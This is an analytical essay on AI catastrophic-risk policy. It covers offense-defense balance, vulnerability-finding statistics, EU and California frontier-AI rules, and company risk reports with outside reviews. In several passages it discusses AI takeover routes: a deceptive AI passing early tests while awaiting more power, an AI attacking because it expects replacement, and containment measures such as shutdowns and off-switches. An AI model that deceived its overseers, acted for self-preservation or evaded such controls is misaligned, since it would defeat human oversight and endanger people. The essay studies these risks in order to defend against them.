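In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of tools such as fuzzers, which test software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tools have for years found bugs on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were rough, with 15-year-olds able for a while to bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face a real risk from AI today.

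The essay calls restrictions on who may have powerful AI, such as chip controls, brittle because a single advance that made training cheaper could defeat them. Resilience spreads the defence across society, but governments neglect it for the same reason. To build it, they have to pass laws, find money and get many agencies to cooperate, whereas they can restrict AI companies almost immediately by executive order.

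Narayanan and Kapoor divide measures for resilience into four groups. Measures in the first three, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, should help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth group includes releasing open models and encouraging competition among developers, which could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously pursuing these measures for now and being ready to change course. Buterin also wants many people to have powerful AI, because he thinks defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor is far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees with him that opposing open-source AI has become riskier.

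*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. This matters because they expect people to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. That would expose a system that misunderstood its instructions, but a system that was deliberately waiting for more power would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that better tools for examining AI can solve, but nobody yet knows whether those tools will improve fast enough.

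### What blocking one route achieves

Suppose an attacker has three routes to a catastrophe, with chances of success of 30%, 20% and 10%. If it can make only one attempt, it takes the best route. If that route is blocked, it switches to the next best, and the risk falls to 20%. Terrorists sometimes responded to security measures in the same way.

An attacker that can try all three routes independently is more dangerous to begin with:

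chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 50%

Blocking the best route reduces the risk to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%, so the same lock removes 22 percentage points instead of 10. Displacement matters less here because the attacker would have tried the other routes anyway.

The last column of the table covers the case where an attacker with one attempt also knows a route that isn't on the defenders' list and works 25% of the time.

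| What the defenders do | One attempt | All three routes | One attempt, with an unlisted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Block the best listed route | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| Block the best two | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Block all three | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Halve the chance of success on every route | 15% | 27% | 15% |

Against the attacker with an unlisted route, the first lock reduces the risk by five percentage points and the other two achieve nothing. Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy" problem is the same difficulty in the context of correcting an AI's goals. A defence that made every route harder, including the unlisted one, would do more good than blocking the best route, whichever of the three attackers came. But once the defenders had blocked two listed routes, the general defence would be better only if an unlisted route existed. The right mix of general defences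 and blocked routes therefore depends on how complete the defenders think their list is.

The calculation treats a failed attempt as harmless to the attacker. In practice, failure might expose the attacker and give the defenders a chance to respond, so an attacker with three routes might not risk using the weaker ones. The routes may also share a weakness. If all three required access to the same network, disconnecting it would block all of them.

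### When losing one domain is enough

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) are fairly hopeful that the routes can be listed. They call the means by which an AI might take over "somewhat definable and consistent". These usually involve exploiting weak systems, manipulating people, and quickly acquiring resources or control over infrastructure. This is compatible with the Observatory's complaint a month earlier that RAND had confined AI to three fields, because these means are much broader than the threats RAND considered. "Manipulating people" covers nearly everything in the section on institutions, so it gives a defender little guidance on what to guard.

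Their other main claim, which they call the single domain theorem, is less hopeful. It holds that the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is almost true by the definition of "sufficient", so the dispute is about which domains are sufficient. Control of a deadly enough weapon might be, but skill at writing propaganda probably is not.

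Engineers often compare layers of safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If an attack must get past three independent layers and each lets through 10% of attacks, only one in 1,000 succeeds. But defences in separate domains don't combine this way, because an attacker can choose which domain to attack. If control of any one of five domains were enough for takeover, and each domain independently had a 95% chance of holding, there would be a 23% chance that at least one fell. Extra layers are therefore most valuable in the weakest domain that could decide the outcome. Otto and SammyDMartin tentatively judge that attackers now have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security.

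They add that defensive AI has to obey the law, while a hostile AI can steal money, break into servers and blackmail people. An AI that worked for the police could act only after a crime, within one country's borders, and might be powerless against a takeover that broke no laws. But it would have public trust, legal funding and official cooperation, none of which a hostile AI could openly use.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

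Computer security gives the best current evidence on whether defences keep up. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) separates figures that other reports had run together:

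| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model identified | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws they confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws marked as disclosed to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Flaws marked as fixed | 217 |

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 26,153 findings and 202 fixes as of early September. In about two months, the model had produced nearly 12,000 more findings, while the record had gained only 15 fixes.

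The contrast looks worse than it is, because most of the findings are unconfirmed and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. A fairer measure is the share of fixes among the roughly 5,000 flaws that maintainers know about, which is about 4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. So the true number of repairs is higher, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

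A shortage of people to check possible flaws slows the hardening of software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company lacks enough human reviewers to check what its models find. Between late August and early November, reviewers checked about 20 possible flaws a day. At that rate, the existing queue alone would take them more than four years. Anthropic's new service scans projects that ask for it, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) objects that this moves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

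The backlog seems to have done little damage so far. Of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited only two. But an attacker needs only one suitable flaw and can use AI to look for it. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warn that defenders can no longer assume they will have time to install a fix after a flaw becomes known. They also describe a better future in which AI continuously finds and repairs flaws, sometimes before the software is released. That would remove much of the human bottleneck, but people would then depend on AI to rewrite the software that protects them. This is safe only if Kokotajlo is wrong and the best AIs are on people's side.

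In biosecurity, too, people find weaknesses and then repair them. In 2025 researchers reported gaps in the software that companies use to screen DNA orders, and developers improved it.

### Anticipation and resilience

In his 1988 book, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger, and *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes his definitions. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear, and to learn from them.

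*Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written days after the accident at Three Mile Island, argues that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have, and that a society that tries to prevent them all will use up the resources it needs to respond to the one it missed. Wildavsky would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they came. In energy policy, this meant using many different sources, so that no single failure could leave a country helpless. But he thought relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond.

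This is good advice for anyone with an incomplete list, since they don't need to complete it. But it relies on learning from mistakes, and people can't learn from extinction or an irreversible takeover. According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. These outcomes are the clearest cases for doing so.

In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) doubts that resilience is generally better, even for unfamiliar dangers. People usually know something about a threat. When plague reached Venice, the authorities knew nothing of bacteria, but they could see that something was spreading disease, so they quarantined arriving ships. Quarantine is a threat-agnostic defence because it would have worked against many other infections too. Baum thinks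 that people could do little to make themselves resilient to an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, and that reducing the chance of its arrival may work better.

Every defence relies on some assumption about the danger. Quarantine works only if the danger travels with people or goods, and air filters work only if it travels through the air. Food reserves help after many kinds of disaster, but they can't stop an intruder in a computer network. The broader a defence is, the less its value depends on the list of threats, but the harder it may be to show that the money was well spent.

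In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies this approach to AI accidents, which he expects to become a normal part of life. He recommends limiting how fast AI agents can act, keeping ways to run infrastructure without AI, and building "firebreaks" that stop a failure in one company from spreading to others. Many of these measures work whatever caused the failure. Jackson uses a simple model to answer the usual objection that companies which pay for such precautions will lose to those that don't. In the model, a country that gets advanced AI later, but has 5% lower costs from accidents, eventually overtakes the leader. This result depends on accidents costing nearly as much as AI earns, or more. If they cost very little, the precautions would bring only a small advantage. Jackson also deals mainly with harms short of a global catastrophe.

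### Keeping recovery possible

Resilience to a hostile AI requires more than resilience to an accident, because the AI may resist every attempt to repair the damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidental losses of control from those in which an AI is working against people. Automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, suit accidents. A hostile AI would adapt, so governments would need increasingly severe measures, from isolating one system to shutting down networks and finally power supplies. They would have to keep these measures in place until they were sure no dormant copies of the AI remained.

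The most severe measures could themselves kill enormous numbers of people. Suppose a worldwide shutdown would certainly stop an AI but would kill 100 million people. Ordering it would reduce expected deaths if the AI otherwise had more than about a 1.2% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. If stores of food and medicine reduced the shutdown's death toll to 10 million, the threshold would fall to about 0.12%. Such stores would make leaders more willing to act, and an AI that knew this might be less willing to attack. Deciding under such uncertainty would still be terrible, and an AI skilled at deception would try to make the risk it posed appear lower than any threshold.

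For cases in which people could never regain control, the paper recommends relying on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around, rather than on outthinking a superintelligence. Robots could be built to stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their permission, and power stations could keep physical off switches that no cyberattack could disable. These measures would force an AI to use less certain methods, such as persuading people.

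Even this plan needs what the paper calls "an exhaustive list of assumptions" that must hold for recovery to remain possible, a list that experts would revise continually. A list of what people must keep under their control could be much shorter than a list of attacks, since the paper names only five kinds of infrastructure that an AI depends on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. But a single wrong assumption could again be enough to defeat the plan.

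### Which attackers each defence can stop

Both kinds of defence lose value as the attacker becomes more capable, and lose it even faster as the attacker gains control of the defences.

| Attacker | Hardening the listed chokepoints | Threat-agnostic defence |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group using AI | Stops many attacks, especially where a material is scarce | Reduces the harm from attacks that get through |
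| A government or a very rich group | Slows it, but it may already own what others cannot get | Reduces the harm, mostly in other countries |
| An AI about as capable as the defenders | Stops many plans, but it may try several at once | Gives people time to notice and contain it |
| A superior optimizer facing independent defenders | Blocks only the routes that truly need the guarded input | May delay or deter it |
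| A superior optimizer that runs the defences | Very little | Very little, apart from physical controls that people still hold |

An AI in the third row might attack before it was ready. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that a system that expected its developers to replace it might attack despite a small chance of success, because waiting would mean certain defeat. Ordinary defences could then stop it, and the failed attempt would warn people about more capable systems. Buterin's argument is strongest when the attacker is this kind of AI or a human.

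Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree most about the fourth row. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take over any system built for hunting. Kokotajlo replies that society deals with murder by catching murderers, since it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour. He thinks that less powerful AIs might safely be misaligned, but that the most powerful ones must not be. Their advice is partly compatible, since clean air and secure software would be useful even if the most powerful AIs were trustworthy. If efforts to keep those AIs trustworthy failed, the same defences might give people more time to respond, provided that people had installed them before the most powerful AI could block them.

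## How laws and AI companies deal with what their lists leave out

Whether people install defences in time depends partly on who must look for which dangers. In 2025 the European Union and California both set out duties for developers of the most advanced AI models. The EU names some dangers and asks developers to search for others, while California uses a single definition of the danger and doesn't require developers to search beyond it.

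### The EU's four named risks and the search for more

The EU's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

1. enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
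2. people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
3. enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks;
4. enabling the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also compile their own list of "risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". To help, the code gives five broad types of risk, including risks to "society as a whole", and examples such as major accidents, harm to democratic processes and "concentration of power". Signatories then keep the risks that are specific to the most advanced abilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. They write scenarios for each of these. Their tests must include "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour, so finding risks doesn't depend entirely on what people think of beforehand.

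The code's rules are stricter for the four named risks. For each one, the developer must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached. For risks the developer identified itself, it may use other criteria if such levels don't suit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must repeat the process until every risk they have identified is acceptable. A danger that nobody identified therefore can't directly delay a release. But the code calls for a safety margin that allows for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been, so a developer whose earlier lists missed something important should leave a wider margin.

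Developers have an incentive not to find new systemic risks, because finding one means they have to write scenarios, set criteria and perhaps hold back a model. Regulators could do some of the searching instead, and developers must take account of relevant information that the EU's AI Office sends them. But the experts who chaired the drafting of the code warned in 2025 that at the AI Office it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a foresight unit and regular reviews of the code, for example every two years.

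### California's threshold

California's law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk by the amount of harm and by what the model does. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the harm is death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give someone "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
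- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people can already get elsewhere in a similar form.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, ended its list of harms with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no catch-all. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and very light-touch. A catch-all is more useful in a law than in a risk table because a court can apply it after the harm, when people can see what happened. But it still gives a company little idea what to test for.

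SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, none of which is a search for dangers outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. One subject is how developers incorporate international standards, which might call for such a search. From 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but the law sets up no such review for the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, was narrower still. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

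### Mirror bacteria under both texts

Neither text existed when scientists warned about mirror bacteria in 2024, but suppose both had applied in 2022 to a developer whose model could help make the bacteria. The people then working towards mirror bacteria were publicly funded scientists who did not want to hurt anyone.

The EU code would have covered them, at least on paper, because its first named risk includes accidents. SB 53 probably would not, because its biological item covers only weapons. Both texts would cover a terrorist who wanted mirror bacteria as a weapon, but the danger was not developing that way.

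The word "foreseeable" is another obstacle in California's law. A lawyer could point to the short warning in *Science* three decades earlier, but the company could reply that hardly any experts had taken it up. The AI Act has a similar limit, since it defines systemic risk by reference to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Both laws therefore depend on what experts have already noticed, although the EU code at least directs developers to gather information through methods such as literature reviews and expert interviews.

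Even under the EU code, the developer might have learned nothing, because a team that based its accident scenarios on known pathogens would have tested only for those.

### A gradual and legal gain of power

The second test is an AI that gains power as officials hand it one decision after another, without breaking any law. This falls outside SB 53 in almost every respect. No one has to die, no single incident causes the harm, and the AI commits no crime. It doesn't evade anyone's control if its users give that control away. If the officials are federal and act lawfully, SB 53 explicitly excludes their activity. The law would apply only if something else went wrong, such as a large theft.

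The EU code comes closer. Its second named risk is that people can no longer reliably shut a model down, though officials who could switch off an AI but don't dare to are a borderline case. The fourth is the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, which need not occur when ministers always follow an AI's honest advice. The best fit is "concentration of power", one of the examples developers must draw on when compiling their own lists. The code also treats harm that is hard or impossible to reverse as a feature of systemic risks.

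A developer could still exclude the danger at the next stage by arguing that dependence on AI comes from thousands of institutions using many companies' products, rather than from its own model. That reading would be reasonable for each company separately, but if they all adopted it, none would assess the danger.

### Proposals in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from 2026, follows California in part. According to ArcaMax, it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and the head of one safety group praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. An override could affect which dangers the law covers as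 well as how strict it is, because a danger missing from the single federal definition might then be missing from the law everywhere in the country.

In July, members of both parties introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a revised version and two other major proposals as they stood in early December. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would let the government block dangerous models, so officials could act on a danger that a developer's own list had missed.

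The three acts differ in how much they depend on describing the harm beforehand. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the check would depend on how advanced the model is. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability can cover an action that nobody foresaw, but it works only if courts and victims survive. It also does little about a gain of power that people agreed to.

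### What the companies track

Companies choose their own categories, subject to these laws, and the choices have changed a good deal in a few years.

| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: catastrophic misuse; autonomous abilities | August 2026 risk report: misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research; known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones |
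| OpenAI | 2023: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | April 2025: biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research | September 2025: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |

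Companies and regulators agree little on which risks to list, as their treatment of persuasion shows. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through other policies, such as its rules for how models behave. In July the EU code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, and in September Google DeepMind added it to its own list. OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it has agreed to assess a danger that its own framework had just dropped.

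OpenAI's 2025 framework is the most explicit about how a new category is added. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that AI adds something to what people could already do, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that might be severe but don't meet all these conditions go on a separate list for research. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to that list, along with AI that copies itself without permission. These conditions are sensible for deciding what to test, but "measurable" favours familiar dangers. People's gradual loss of power might be severe and irreversible but still not qualify, because nobody has a good test for it.

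Anthropic's separate category for novel weapons partly avoids this problem because it can include a plan that nobody has described, as long as it is chemical or biological. Mirror bacteria used as a weapon would fit. None of the four categories in the risk report is specifically about people using AI for cyberattacks, although the company works on that danger elsewhere, for example through Project Glasswing.

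Anthropic has also changed how its policy handles gaps in its knowledge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the third version of the policy gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility lets a company add a new danger to its list quickly. But a promise to stop when it lacked adequate assurance could have covered unlisted dangers too, since the company would have had to show that it had not missed anything important.

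### How a low rating depends on the pathways

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". They based their argument on the pathways to catastrophe that seemed most salient. The company's full reports since then have made a stronger claim about how well they cover the pathways. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* called its first threat model "Sabotage". The August 2026 *Risk Report* renamed it "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and included the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient".

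The August report describes eight pathways for this threat. In some, an AI undermines safety research or helps a later misaligned model. In others it escapes control, or interferes with decisions at other AI companies or in major governments. The argument then divides the risk into three parts:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through any others + risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose

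The case that the second part is small depends on the claim about threat modelling, which seems to rest mainly on Anthropic's staff having thought hard and found no other important pathway. The claim takes up about two of the report's 186 pages. The four headings in the section on limitations cover hidden abilities, sudden changes as models grow, models detecting that they are being tested, and misalignment that appears only in some situations, but none covers a missing pathway.

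Suppose each of the eight pathways had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, or about 0.8% together. Suppose also that there was a 10% chance the list had missed an important pathway, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it had. The unlisted risk would then be 1%, more than the eight listed pathways combined. Halving every listed risk would only reduce the total from 1.8% to 1.4%. These figures are invented, but they show why two pages on whether the list is complete can matter as much as dozens on the pathways in it.

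Anthropic has become less confident about some of the dangers already on its list. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company raised the severity of two of its four threat models, though neither went above "low". Misalignment went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less sure of this because models had reached the top of its best tests.

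METR's reviews are the best available outside check. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

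If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe by any route, nobody needs a complete list of routes. As models improve, that reassurance disappears, and the company has to rely more on its claim that its list covers the possible routes.

METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its rating, partly because the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By August Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

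Reviewers also have to limit their scope. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarizes METR's May assessment of four leading companies, says that METR left out the ways AI might indirectly undermine human control. This probably made the project manageable, but it excluded some of the routes to catastrophe that are hardest to see.

### The case for short lists and the case for open duties

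A short legal list makes it clear what companies must do. A company can work out whether a danger meets SB 53's threshold, and the state can penalise it for a materially false statement about a catastrophic risk. A duty to search for new dangers is much harder to enforce, because when a developer misses one, a regulator has to decide whether the developer searched badly or nobody could have found the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. Claims to have searched widely enough are probably among the hardest to check.

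A short list also saves testers time. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for designing and running the tests for most systemic risks. At that pace, one team testing ten risks in turn would take 200 working days, or most of a year, and by then the company might have replaced the model. Testing several risks at once would be faster but would require more specialists, who are scarce.

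Both test cases fell partly or wholly outside the short list, which is the case for open duties. California could have covered mirror bacteria just by adding accidents to the biological item. The gradual gain of power is harder to add because it involves no single incident, crime or death toll, the features that make SB 53 clear.

Koessler and Schuett warn that taxonomies can look more complete than they are. This applies to both approaches, but it is more serious for a law because companies tend to organise their work around what the law defines. If a law omits a risk, companies may not test for it, and the public may leave it out of their idea of what "safe" means. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems, so few have a longer list of their own to use instead.

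Koessler and Schuett recommend using several techniques together. Scenario analysis starts from a development and works forwards to its possible dangers. Someone who started from AI that can combine the literature of chemistry, synthetic biology and immunology might have arrived at mirror bacteria. The fishbone method starts from a harm and works backwards by repeatedly asking how it could occur. Someone who started from a government that can no longer overrule its AI would quite quickly arrive at delegation, which can happen without any crime or deadly incident.

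A law could require such a search without requiring it to succeed. Developers would record who searched, which methods they used, and which dangers they considered and rejected. Regulators could check these records and compare them across companies to find dangers that only one company took seriously. The EU code already calls for much of this work. SB 53 would have to add the search as an eleventh subject that developers' frameworks must cover.
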